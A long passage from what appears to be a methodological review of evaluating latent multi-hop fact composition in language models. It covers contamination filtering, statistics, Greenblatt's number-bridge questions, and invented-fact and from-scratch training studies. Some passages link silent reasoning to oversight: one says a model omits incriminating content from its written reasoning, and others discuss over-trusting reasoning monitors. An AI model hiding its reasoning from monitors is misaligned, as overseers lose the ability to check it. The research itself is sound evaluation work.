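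The number of questions left matters too. There were only 166 country questions to begin with, and each model's score counts only those whose facts it knows. Suppose 30 questions remain and a model answers 24 of them (80%). The usual margin of error is unreliable with so few items, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For an observed proportion p among n questions, the 95% Wilson interval, as given in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), is

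(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.8 and n = 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 90%, so 30 questions are too few to rule out a true score of 65% on questions of this kind. If the score before the filter was 84.5%, a fall to 65% would be a relative loss of nearly a quarter, far more than 3%. Testing five models doesn't make the sample five times larger, because all five answer the same questions.

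### An exact check on one small model

Yang and colleagues could check OLMo 7B's training data directly instead of using a proxy, because its developers had published the training sequences in order. They tested 557 saved versions of the model, one for every thousand training steps. In 110 cases, the model learned both single-hop facts at some point, never showed signs of guessing, and was never trained on a sequence containing both e1 and e3. It answered 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13, the first correct answer came after the model had learned both facts.

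One question was about the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. OLMo's training data repeatedly mentioned the university with the Philippines, and the Philippines with its anthem, *Lupang Hinirang*. The model learned to answer the two single-hop questions and later the two-hop question, although the university and the anthem never appeared together.

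The success rate is 13 out of 110, or 12%, with a Wilson interval from 7% to 19%. A question counts as a success if any saved version of the model answered it correctly, which is easier than answering correctly at the end of training, so the rate isn't comparable with the other models' SOCRATES scores.

Even so, the result suggests that a fairly small model can sometimes combine two facts that it read separately, though it doesn't show how often GPT-4o does so.

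### How to rescore a benchmark

The SOCRATES comparison would be easier to interpret if the flagged and clean questions had differed only in whether e1 and e3 share a document. A builder who still has the flagged questions can get closer to that:

1. Fix the matching rule and the list of names before looking at any model's score.
2. Keep the flagged questions, and score both halves by the same strict rules.
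3. Compare flagged and clean questions that have the same relations and similarly well-known entities.
4. Give an interval for every score, allowing for questions that share a bridge.
5. Report each bridge type separately, with the number of questions behind it.

The order in step 1 matters because a builder who tries several thresholds can easily end up with the one that makes contamination look worst. Meta chose the threshold for each benchmark that gave the largest significant performance gain. That is a reasonable way to find a threshold that detects harmful contamination, but the resulting gain probably overestimates the effect.

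In Step 2, the flagged questions serve as a comparison group and stay out of the headline accuracy. Without them, a benchmark builder can report accuracy on the questions that remain after filtering but can't say what the filter changed.

### Matching the two halves

*Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a contamination test based on models' internal states, warns that comparing suspect items with clean ones is circular if easy items are also more likely to recur online. It proposes estimating each item's difficulty from a panel of other models that either predate the benchmark or have clean training data, and then comparing items of equal difficulty. This works well for leaked test items, because a model older than the benchmark can't have been trained on it, but less well for composed facts, because an older model was trained on many of the same web pages and may have memorized the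 same links.

For composed facts, it is safer to match on counts from the corpus. The builder can sort questions by their pair of relations, then by how many documents mention e1, how many mention e3, and how many support each single-hop fact. Bands that each cover a factor of ten (10 to 99 documents, 100 to 999 and so on) are fine enough for most purposes. An invented example with only two bands for e1 shows what matching can do:

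| | Flagged questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known e1 | 60 of 400 correct (15%) | 6 of 50 correct (12%) |
| Obscure e1 | 5 of 100 correct (5%) | 18 of 450 correct (4%) |
| Total | 65 of 500 correct (13%) | 24 of 500 correct (4.8%) |

Most of the apparent effect of memory came from the flagged half having more famous people in it. In the totals, accuracy appears to drop by a factor of 2.7 when the flagged questions are removed, but the difference between the halves is only 3 points for well-known people and 1 point for obscure ones. Averaging these differences in the proportions of the clean half (10% well known, 90% obscure) gives 1.2 points, compared with 8.2 before the adjustment. Using the proportions of the flagged half gives 2.6 points.

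The remaining difference still doesn't measure memory alone. Within a band, flagged questions may be easier for reasons the counts don't capture, and a shared document may help the model by supplying both single-hop facts. Very famous entities share documents with almost everything, so their bands may have no clean questions for comparison. The builder should leave those bands out and report how many questions that removed. The 12% in the example is also uncertain, since 6 correct answers out of 50 give an interval from 6% to 24%.

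Leaked items allow a simpler comparison. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's answers to an original item and its paraphrase. Both versions require the same skill, so no matching is necessary. This comparison doesn't help with memorized compositions, because a model can still recall them when the question is reworded.

### Questions that share a bridge

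The Wilson formula assumes that questions are independent, but two-hop questions often aren't. Yang and colleagues preferred relations in which many starting entities lead to the same bridge, because this makes the answer harder to guess. As a result, 4,484 of the SOCRATES questions ask who won a prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in some person's birth year. Most of these people were presumably born within a century or so of each other, so there are dozens of questions for each year. If a model doesn't connect 1921 with that year's laureate, it will fail all the questions that pass through 1921.

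Treating the questions as independent gives GPT-4o's 7.6% an interval from about 6.9% to 8.3%, which is almost certainly too narrow. A cluster bootstrap corrects for this by resampling bridge entities instead of individual questions. The builder randomly draws as many bridge entities as in the original set, with replacement, takes all the questions belonging to each one drawn, and recalculates the score. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores from 2,000 repetitions.

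In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, where many trials shared the same game and prompt, the correction typically made the intervals for individual models 4.1 times wider. The factor for SOCRATES could be quite different, but if it were also 4.1, GPT-4o's interval would run from about 5% to 10%, and its difference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not be statistically significant.

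Benchmark builders can avoid some of this trouble when they choose the questions. In TwoHopFact, Yang and colleagues used each bridge entity only once within a question type, which makes the set smaller but means each question adds more information.

### Comparing models

Each model is scored on its own set of questions after filtering. A model that knows fewer obscure facts may get an easier set, or one with a larger share of country questions. To compare models of different sizes, Yang and colleagues therefore used only the questions whose single-hop facts all the compared models knew, and which were neither guessable nor unusable for any of them. On that common set, GPT-4o answered 118 more questions correctly than the smaller GPT-4o mini, a lead of 6.7 percentage points. These figures imply a common set of about 1,760 questions, less than a third of those GPT-4o could be scored on alone.

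Adding more models shrinks the common set further, and the rare bridge types run out of questions first. For a type with fewer than about 30 questions, a count ("9 of 12 correct") is better than a percentage. A builder who needs an overall score can average the scores of the larger types using weights chosen in advance, and should publish those weights next to the result.

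## Writing questions whose answers nobody has written down

A corpus filter discards most of the questions it starts with. The alternative is to join real facts so arbitrarily that nobody would have had a reason to write down the result. Greenblatt built a dataset this way, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla (e1) died at 86 (e2), and element 86 is radon (e3).

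Compositional Celebrities was also built in the hope that nobody had written down the answers to its questions, but most of those questions failed a co-occurrence check. Greenblatt's pairings are more unusual because a number links the two facts.

### Numbers as the bridge

A question can use any fact whose value is a whole number to select an item from any numbered list. Greenblatt's starting facts include atomic numbers, ages at death, the number of seats a US state has in Congress or in its own lower house, and trivia such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote. The number then identifies an element, a state (by the order in which states joined the union) or the winner of one of nine awards. For awards, the question adds the number to 1900 to get a year. Some questions then ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

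Greenblatt excluded phrases that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" is so commonly used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may process it as "Andrew Johnson", which would make a two-hop question single-hop. No question uses the same type of template twice, and questions about awards use only years with a single winner. The rule that a constant guess should succeed less than 5% of the time applies to the bridge as well as the answer.

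To check that the questions were fair, Greenblatt tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the single-hop facts, and it got 99.7% right. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly, including longer chains, when it could write out its reasoning. So when Opus 4.5 fails without writing out its reasoning, a missing fact or a faulty question is hardly ever the cause. This hasn't been established for older models. If GPT-4 got only 90% of the facts right for each hop, we would expect it to get both right for about 81% of the questions, and its latent composability would be somewhat higher than its raw accuracy.

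### What the models scored

Greenblatt's results date from around the start of 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions, probably with the best-scoring of three prompt styles. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

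The choice of facts also affected scores. On a version limited to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier version left out.

In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler also raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics, from 45% to 51%. The gain is modest evidence against memorization, because a model that has memorized the answer shouldn't need extra computation to produce it. But filler might also help a model retrieve something it only half remembers. In an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic describes the computation that filler allows as almost entirely parallel. If so, filler gives a model more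 attempts at retrieving the facts but few, if any, extra sequential steps.

Greenblatt estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated Gemini's scores. Responses were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. Gemini also failed the four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have enabled it to answer. The unusual prompt might even have lowered its scores.

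### Adding two facts together

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market. One asked whether, by 2026, a model could give the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). The other asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead).

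Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for the sum 128 times each, and both were right every time. On the element question, Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts.

By then, Gao's questions had been public for almost three years, so a perfect score on the sum could reflect item leakage. Asking 128 times doesn't rule this out, because a model would also repeat a memorized answer every time. Greenblatt therefore generated new questions of both kinds. On the new sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% (with the question repeated five times) and Gemini scored 89.0% (with filler). On the new element questions, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%.

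The new sums suggest that Gao's first question was easy for these models. It's less clear whether the second was, since Gemini scored 80% on Gao's version but only 36% on the new ones. Greenblatt points out that the number of faces on a cube is especially small and easy to add. Leakage could have contributed, though the question had been public for three years and Opus 4.5 evidently still hadn't learned the answer.

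Greenblatt also asked Gemini to add up six numerical facts at once. The median answer was 288, and Gemini came within 10 of the right total about 75% of the time. A close but wrong total suggests that the model was calculating, because a memorized total would normally be exact. However, these questions test something different from a two-hop chain. A model can look up all six numbers in parallel, whereas in a chain it needs the first fact to know which second fact to look up.

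### Later models on new questions

Runs of Greenblatt's dataset on later models are hard to find. The closest substitute is a small test by Subramani, who wrote 24 new prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026). Subramani told the models to answer with their first token and ran each prompt at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any response. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

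Four of the questions are versions of one puzzle. A capital city has an airport named after an inventor, and the model has to count the letters in that person's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The shortest version names the city, and each longer version adds another fact at the start.

| Where the question starts | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
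| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The city where Einstein was born | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four versions have the same answer, so if Astra had simply favored that answer for questions of this kind, it should have done about equally well on all of them. Instead, its accuracy fell as the chain grew, as one would expect from a model that was following the steps.

Sol's 30% on the shortest version is weaker evidence, because most surnames have between four and ten letters. A model that understands only the end of the question therefore has about seven elements to choose from. Anyone who copies the design should use a final step that has more possible answers.

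Subramani had just made up the questions, and so is very confident that they hadn't leaked. Writing new questions prevents leakage, at least on the first run, but a model may still have memorized the combined result of some steps in the chain. For example, Belgrade's airport is called Nikola Tesla Airport, so getting from the city to the inventor takes one step at most. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps on some questions and calls the test less systematic than a benchmark.

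Astra's lead over Sol matters for oversight because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Subramani suspects that Astra's silent ability comes from a looped design, in which information passes through the same layers more than once, giving the model several chances to look up a fact. Two models and 24 prompts are too few to confirm this.

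### How many answers would somebody have to write?

Greenblatt reasonably claims only to have made memorization difficult. How difficult depends partly on how many composed facts the templates allow, which is fewer than it seems.

Suppose the builder has a list of 500 famous people. There are 118 elements, so it might look as if the Tesla template allows 500 × 118 = 59,000 pairings. But each person died at only one age, and that age determines the element. The template therefore yields 500 true composed facts, one for each person. Each age can also lead to a state or to a winner of one of the nine awards, which makes 11 lists in total:

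500 people × 11 lists = 5,500 composed facts at most

The true number is lower, because an age at death of 86 can't correspond to any of the 50 states, and some award years had several winners.

People are unlikely to have written many of these 5,500 sentences, but a program could produce them all in a moment. At 15 words each, they would come to about 82,500 words, the length of a novel. There is no sign that any developer has generated such text, and a model trained on it would probably have scored far above 60%.

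Sums are different because any number can be added to any other. With 500 ages and 118 atomic numbers, there are 59,000 sums of one age and one atomic number. With 700 facts of all kinds, there are about 160 trillion ways to choose six to add, too many for any training corpus to contain. A builder worried mainly about synthetic text could use sums of several facts, but these would test parallel recall and arithmetic instead of chains.

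### Some of the answers are on one page

Greenblatt's random sample of ten two-hop questions includes one whose answer is the motto of the 35th state to join the union, West Virginia. An encyclopedia's page on West Virginia probably lists both its order of admission and its motto, *Montani semper liberi*, in the same summary box. A model could have learned a direct link between "35th state" and the motto, or at least have been trained on text that gives the two facts together. The sample also has a similar question about the 16th state, and one whose answer is the birthday of the actress who won an Oscar for a film released in 1966. That was Elizabeth Taylor, and any full biography of her includes both the award and the birthday.

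Three of the ten questions join facts that belong on the same page. These three start from a bare number or year, not from an unrelated person or element. With a sample of ten, the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 60%. Anyone who runs Greenblatt's generator can count such questions exactly.

If the share is 30%, and we make the harsh assumption that Gemini 3 Pro answered all of these questions from memory, it still answered 43% of the others correctly, since (60 − 30) ÷ 70 = 0.43. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives (31 − 30) ÷ 70, or about 1%, so memorization could explain almost all of its score.

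Gemini's 34% on three-hop questions is stronger evidence of composition than its 60% on two-hop questions, because all the three-hop examples that Greenblatt lists contain a jump between unrelated facts. One that Gemini answered correctly asks for the birth year of the actor who won an Oscar for a film released in (1900 + the age at which Michael Faraday died). Even if the model has memorized the film year and the birth year as a single fact about the actor, it still has to get from Faraday to the film year, and no ordinary page would connect those two.

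A jump that looks unrelated can still link names that appear together in text. Another question in the sample asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). Technetium is element 43, and the 1943 prize went to George de Hevesy for the use of radioactive tracers. Hospitals now use technetium as a tracer in millions of scans, so histories of nuclear medicine often mention both de Hevesy and technetium. A model might therefore connect the two names, even though nobody would have written the composed fact. A builder can't be expected to notice every such coincidence, so even strange questions need a search.

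### The search that would settle it

Greenblatt reports no corpus search, but adding one wouldn't be difficult. Yang and colleagues dropped every question whose e1 and e3 might have appeared together in training, and the same rule would work here with a few changes:

1. Search for the full name of e1 with the answer. "Tesla" alone is also a car and a unit of magnetism, so the query should be "Nikola Tesla" with "radon".
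2. If the question starts from a bare number, search for the phrase that gives the number its meaning. For West Virginia, that means "35th state" or "thirty-fifth state" with the motto.
3. Sort the matching questions into those where some document contains both single-hop facts and those where the names merely share a document.
4. Score each group separately within each template, alongside the questions with no match.

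If a question's answer is a common word, a search for pages that mention both the answer and the question's subject will nearly always find a match. For example, a question might ask which element's atomic number equals the number of seats Colorado has in the US House of Representatives. Colorado has eight seats, so the answer is oxygen, and thousands of pages about hiking at high altitude must mention both Colorado and oxygen. For such questions, the builder can count a page as a match only if a phrase like "atomic number" appears close to both names, and can report the results separately.

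Gemini's score on the questions with no match would show how much the headline result depends on memory. If it still scored about 60%, neither composed facts in the searched text nor associations between the names could explain that score. Two hundred such questions would give a useful estimate, with an interval of 53% to 67% around a score of 60%. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, because obscure names are also harder to recall. The search would also cover only public text.

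Balesni and colleagues avoid a search by teaching models invented facts. But models seem to be much worse at combining invented facts than facts they learned in pretraining, so real facts are still worth testing.

### What a missing database link can show

Detkov and colleagues built ImplicitHop, published in October 2026, by taking random walks through Wikidata rather than by choosing strange pairings. The walks followed 30 kinds of relation, such as director, founder, father and birth year, and the team kept 200 chains of each length from one to six hops. They excluded any chain in which two non-adjacent entities were directly linked in Wikidata. They do not report searching any text corpus.

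Their own example, "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", shows how much this rule can miss. The director, Steven Spielberg, was born in 1946. Wikidata has no relation for the birth year of a film's director, so it has no direct link between *Jaws* and 1946, and the chain passes. But almost any short biography of Spielberg begins with his birth date and soon mentions *Jaws*, so a co-occurrence check would reject the question.

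The link is missing because of how people organize databases. An editor stores the birth year once, under Spielberg, because repeating it under every Spielberg film would be wasteful and invite mistakes. Writers, however, put related facts side by side whenever it helps the reader. It is therefore normal for Wikidata to lack a composed fact, even a widely known one. Detkov and colleagues also chose popular entities, which people write about most.

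The three main models scored 37–64% on two-hop questions from memory. Each score is based on at most 200 chains, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points or more. No model scored above 12% on questions with four or more hops. A limited ability to compose facts would produce this decline, but so would reliance on memorized answers, since people are much less likely to write down a connection that takes four steps to explain.

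The versions with the facts in the prompt are cleaner. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two- and three-hop questions when the prompt contained a lookup table for each step and repeated the problem. So these models can follow two links when the facts are in the prompt, but they have trouble retrieving the facts and joining them at the same time.

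A third version put the facts in the prompt under their real names. At six hops, accuracy rose to 36–71%, compared with 4–29% for invented names and 2–6% from memory alone. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing on both the prompt and its memory. Real names also let a model use any association between the two ends of a chain, which invented names rule out. A text search for the end points of the six-hop chains would help distinguish between these explanations.

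### Keeping the questions fresh

The Tesla question, Gao's two questions and the examples in Greenblatt's post have all been public for months or years, so a benchmark builder should leave them out of any new score. Subramani published the questions on a forum but kept the answers on a separate site to keep models from being trained on them. That slows leakage but doesn't stop it, since a crawler can visit the other site too.

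Greenblatt removed the files of fact-addition questions from a public repository but left the program that generates them, which has a command for making new sets of 300. Anyone can check the method or run it again, and the repository has no finished answer key for a crawler to find. A benchmark builder can still put a canary string in any file that has to be shared.

A newly generated set can repeat published questions, especially if its template yields few composed facts. Suppose ten research groups each draw 300 questions at random from the 5,500 in the invented example and publish them. About 43% of the questions in the next draw will already be public. If the groups draw from the 59,000 sums instead, about 5% will be. A builder who expects to reuse the templates for years should therefore start with long lists of people and facts, and add to them between releases.

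A random seed is the number that determines a program's "random" choices, so everyone who runs the program with the same seed gets the same output. Detkov and colleagues fixed the seed for the random networks in their companion benchmark so that others could reproduce them exactly. That is good practice for checking a published result, but a new test needs a new seed, which the builder should keep private until the scores are out.

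Old question sets remain useful for comparison. If a new model scores 75% on 300 questions published two years ago and 60% on 300 new ones from the same templates, leakage is the likely reason, because the 15-point gap is about twice the margin of error. The new set should exclude every question from the old one and have the same mix of templates.

The facts behind a question can also change. Colorado had seven House seats until January 2023, so the answer to Greenblatt's question about Colorado used to be nitrogen. A model that remembers the old number and reasons correctly from it will be marked wrong. Builders should check the answer key before each release and drop facts that changed recently enough for models to have read both versions.

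## Controlling what the model has read: invented facts and models trained from scratch

With real facts, a corpus search can make a memorized answer unlikely but can't rule it out. Researchers can rule it out by inventing the facts. Suppose they make up a person called Russ, whose spouse, Hay, was born in a made-up city called Showing. No web page gives the birthplace of Russ's spouse, so a model that learns the two facts and then names the city can't have memorized the answer in pretraining.

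Every way of teaching a model these facts makes the test less realistic. Putting the facts in the prompt tests how well the model combines what it is reading, which is easier than combining what it remembers. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, stores the facts in a realistic model's memory, but perhaps in a different form from facts learned in pretraining. Researchers who train a model from scratch know everything it has read, but they can usually afford to train only a tiny one.

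### Two invented facts

Russ, Hay and Showing come from Balesni and colleagues, who invented 693 chains of this kind and wrote each question and answer in 30 wordings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on data that included the single-hop facts for every chain. For 450 of the chains, the data also included the two-hop questions, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn the task. The two-hop questions for the other 243 chains served as the test.

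The four models recalled the single-hop facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without it, they all performed at chance. Low accuracy can hide partial knowledge, so the researchers also measured the probability that the two open models assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model may have failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order. Text passes through a model's layers once, so the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. This alone wouldn't explain chance accuracy if facts landed in layers at random, because about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be near 50%. To test the idea, they trained the first facts into earlier layers of Llama and the second facts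 into later ones. Accuracy stayed at chance. It also stayed there when they added a training signal that pushed the model to represent the bridge while it read the question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its subtitle said that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The final version, from November 2025, has a new title and describes models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, based on evidence from easier versions of the task.

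### Both facts in one place

When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a chain in the same training document, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions. Adding sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Putting facts about three other couples between the two facts of the chain lowered accuracy, and facts about ten other couples lowered it to chance. Even then, the model assigned a higher probability to the correct city than to a random one.

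This is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. A model that reads "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" learns to predict "Showing" from text that includes "Russ", so it can form a direct link between them. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Inventing the facts kept the answer out of the pretraining data, but the model could still learn the direct link from the training document.

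Llama also succeeded without any fine-tuning when the prompt gave both facts among facts about ten other couples. Here it can't have stored a link from Russ to Showing, so it must have used the prompt.

### One invented fact and one real one

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that combine invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues made up people with ties to real things, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model who created Nadia's favorite language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but nobody had connected Nadia to Odersky.

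In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned separately on each of 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts. The resulting models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and they answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If nearly all the correct answers came from questions whose real fact the model knew, latent composability, the share of those questions answered correctly, was about 30%.

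Default answers can't explain this result. The researchers compared the probability Llama gave each correct answer with the probability it gave answers shuffled among the questions. A model that always favored a famous programmer would do equally well on both, but Llama did much better on the correct answers.

The paper concludes that models can compose separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural. That conclusion is broader than the experiment, in which the invented fact always came first in the chain. Studies of models trained from scratch, described below, suggest the order matters.

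### False failures and false successes

Researchers who test only real facts may mistake memory for reasoning. Balesni and colleagues also warn that someone who ran only the experiment with two invented facts might wrongly conclude that models can't reason silently, and so put too much trust in monitoring their written reasoning. The models' failure in that experiment might instead come from the way fine-tuning stores facts.

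They suggest how this could happen. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay". To find Hay's birthplace, the model has to use Hay to look up another fact, and the internal representation it learned for producing the word may not work for that.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a similar explanation in cases where the bridge is a real entity. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan can repeat that fact, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, it often gives the leader of the old country or just "Japan". Shi took the model's internal state from reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted it where the model was processing "the country of citizenship of" that person. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%,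 so the second lookup could still work once the model had the bridge in a usable form.

Shi then added a training signal that makes the phrase describing the bridge produce the same internal state as the bridge's name. The training data contained no two-hop questions. On Balesni and colleagues' mixed benchmark, Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the added signal. When the question named the real entity, the model answered 67% correctly, a practical ceiling for the two-hop score. So fine-tuning caused much of the failure. But the signal trains the bridge directly, which ordinary training doesn't do, so the 49% doesn't show how often models compose facts unaided. The method also requires an entity the model already knows, so it can't explain the failure with Russ and Hay.

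Controlled experiments can produce false successes too. Shi found that ordinary fine-tuning gave 81–89% accuracy when the new fact came last in the chain. But Shi trained a separate copy of the model on each edited case for 40 passes, and these copies correctly answered only 26–42% of the questions that the original model had got right about other subjects of the same relation. Such a copy may give its new answer to almost any similar question. Anyone who teaches a model one fact at a time therefore needs control questions with a different correct answer.

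### 100,000 invented people

Karmim and colleagues put invented facts into pretraining instead of adding them by fine-tuning. They wrote biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The pretraining text could include both single-hop facts and two-hop sentences about half of the people, the exposed group, but only single-hop facts about the other half. Nobody in one group had a friend or enemy in the other. The main model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

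After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group. The table gives two-hop accuracy for five of the conditions.

| Two-hop text in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") | 2% | 2% |
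| Sentences that leave it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") | 54% | 1% |
| Database-style records that leave it out | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |

The paper says the model transfers what it learned to "unseen questions" about exposed people, but these questions were unseen only in fine-tuning. The people in the test had been in the exposed group during pretraining, and the sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend states the exact fact that a test question asks for. Karmim and colleagues don't report withholding any combinations from the pretraining text.

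The sentences without a bridge contained enough text to state every composed fact several times. Each of the 50,000 exposed people has two relations that can start a chain, and each friend or enemy has eight facts that can end it, which gives 800,000 composed facts. Adding these sentences increased the distinct text from 60 million to about 130 million tokens, or about 87 added tokens for each composed fact.

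The model's mistakes also point to recall. In the condition that reached 76% two-hop accuracy, it could name an exposed person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. Every two-hop question starts with one of these relations, so a model that had to identify the friend or enemy first should have scored around 60% at most, apart from lucky guesses. In a separate analysis, the model answered 60% of the two-hop questions for which it answered both single-hop questions correctly. If it was combining facts, this figure should be higher than its overall accuracy, but it is lower. The figures may come from different runs, because the main results give 99% single-hop accuracy for the same condition. A model might also hold enough information about a friend to find the birthplace without being able to produce the name. Even so, recall is the simplest explanation for most of the 54–76% accuracy.

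The result for unexposed people is more reliable. In the last condition in the table, the model correctly answered 82% of single-hop questions about them but only 1% of two-hop questions, so practice with other people's facts didn't help.

The sentences that name the bridge put e1, e2 and e3 side by side, yet they didn't help. Training on text that contained both ends of a chain was not enough to give this small model a usable shortcut. This is another reason not to count every match in a co-occurrence check as a memorized answer.

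### Does exposure store answers or teach composing?

To test whether a model has learned more than a list of answers, researchers have to leave particular combinations of facts out of the training text, use the same facts in other combinations, and see whether the model can answer the missing ones.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch this way. Their larger dataset had 500 entities and 20 relations, which gave 40,000 possible two-hop questions. They trained a model on all the single-hop facts and half of the questions, then tested it on 3,000 of the others, and it got 99.9% right. Each fact was part of 20 questions, so the training data included about ten questions that used it, but none of the test questions.

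Longer chains needed far more training questions. With the 20,000 that were enough for two hops, the model correctly answered under 3% of three- and four-hop questions. It needed about 200,000 to learn three hops and 2 million to learn four, or 40,000 and 100,000 when it was taught shorter chains first. Yao and colleagues also altered the internal states of a four-hop model and found that it looked up the intermediate entities one after another in successive layers. This is good evidence that training on combined facts can teach a model to compose.

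Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, approached the question through storage. Earlier work had found that a model can store about two bits of facts per parameter. For 10,000 people with 17 relations each, the approximate requirements are:

| What the model stores | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Each single-hop fact once, reusable for both hops | 2.3 million |
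| Each single-hop fact twice, once for each hop | 4.5 million |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 38 million |

A model with 3 million parameters can store about 6 million bits, or 2 bits per parameter, which is enough to store the facts twice but not to store all the answers. Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and storing each fact twice fit their measurements best. Two copies make sense if a model can't return to its early layers for a second lookup. The fit wasn't perfect, since these models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter even on single-hop questions.

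The models could answer two-hop questions missing from their training data, but only if each fact had appeared in training in the same position the question required. If a fact had been used only as a first hop, the models couldn't use it as a second hop.

In one setting, very small models did store each answer separately. Each person had only four relations, and the training data contained ten two-hop questions for every single-hop question. The models seem to have filled their capacity with individual answers before they learned the single-hop facts, and they couldn't answer any two-hop questions that weren't in the training data. Johnston and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to find the bridge in the models' internal states. The bridge was no easier to find in models that composed than in models that memorized.

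In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, models always failed on questions whose second fact had never been part of a two-hop example. When this was true only of the first fact, the standard model eventually learned to answer. According to the researchers, when a model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, as they must when it comes second in a chain.

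If the same is true of large models, it would help explain Balesni and colleagues' results. The second fact in the mixed experiment was real and may have appeared in many combinations in the pretraining data, while the second fact in the experiment with two invented facts had never been part of a combination. A chain with a real first fact and an invented second one would be a good test of this explanation.

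A looped model, the design Subramani suspects GPT-6 Astra uses, can reduce the need for practice because it can reuse its single-hop facts on the second pass through its layers. The looped model in the same study answered 97% of questions in which only the second fact was unpracticed and 84% of those in which both facts were.

Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that looping isn't always enough for a model to combine facts it has only seen separately. They invented two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The training data included the single-hop facts of both worlds but two-hop sentences from only one. Three existing model designs, two of them looped, correctly answered at most 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the other world. The training data may have had too few two-hop sentences, with two or four per fact in the world that had them,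 compared with about seven in the earlier study.

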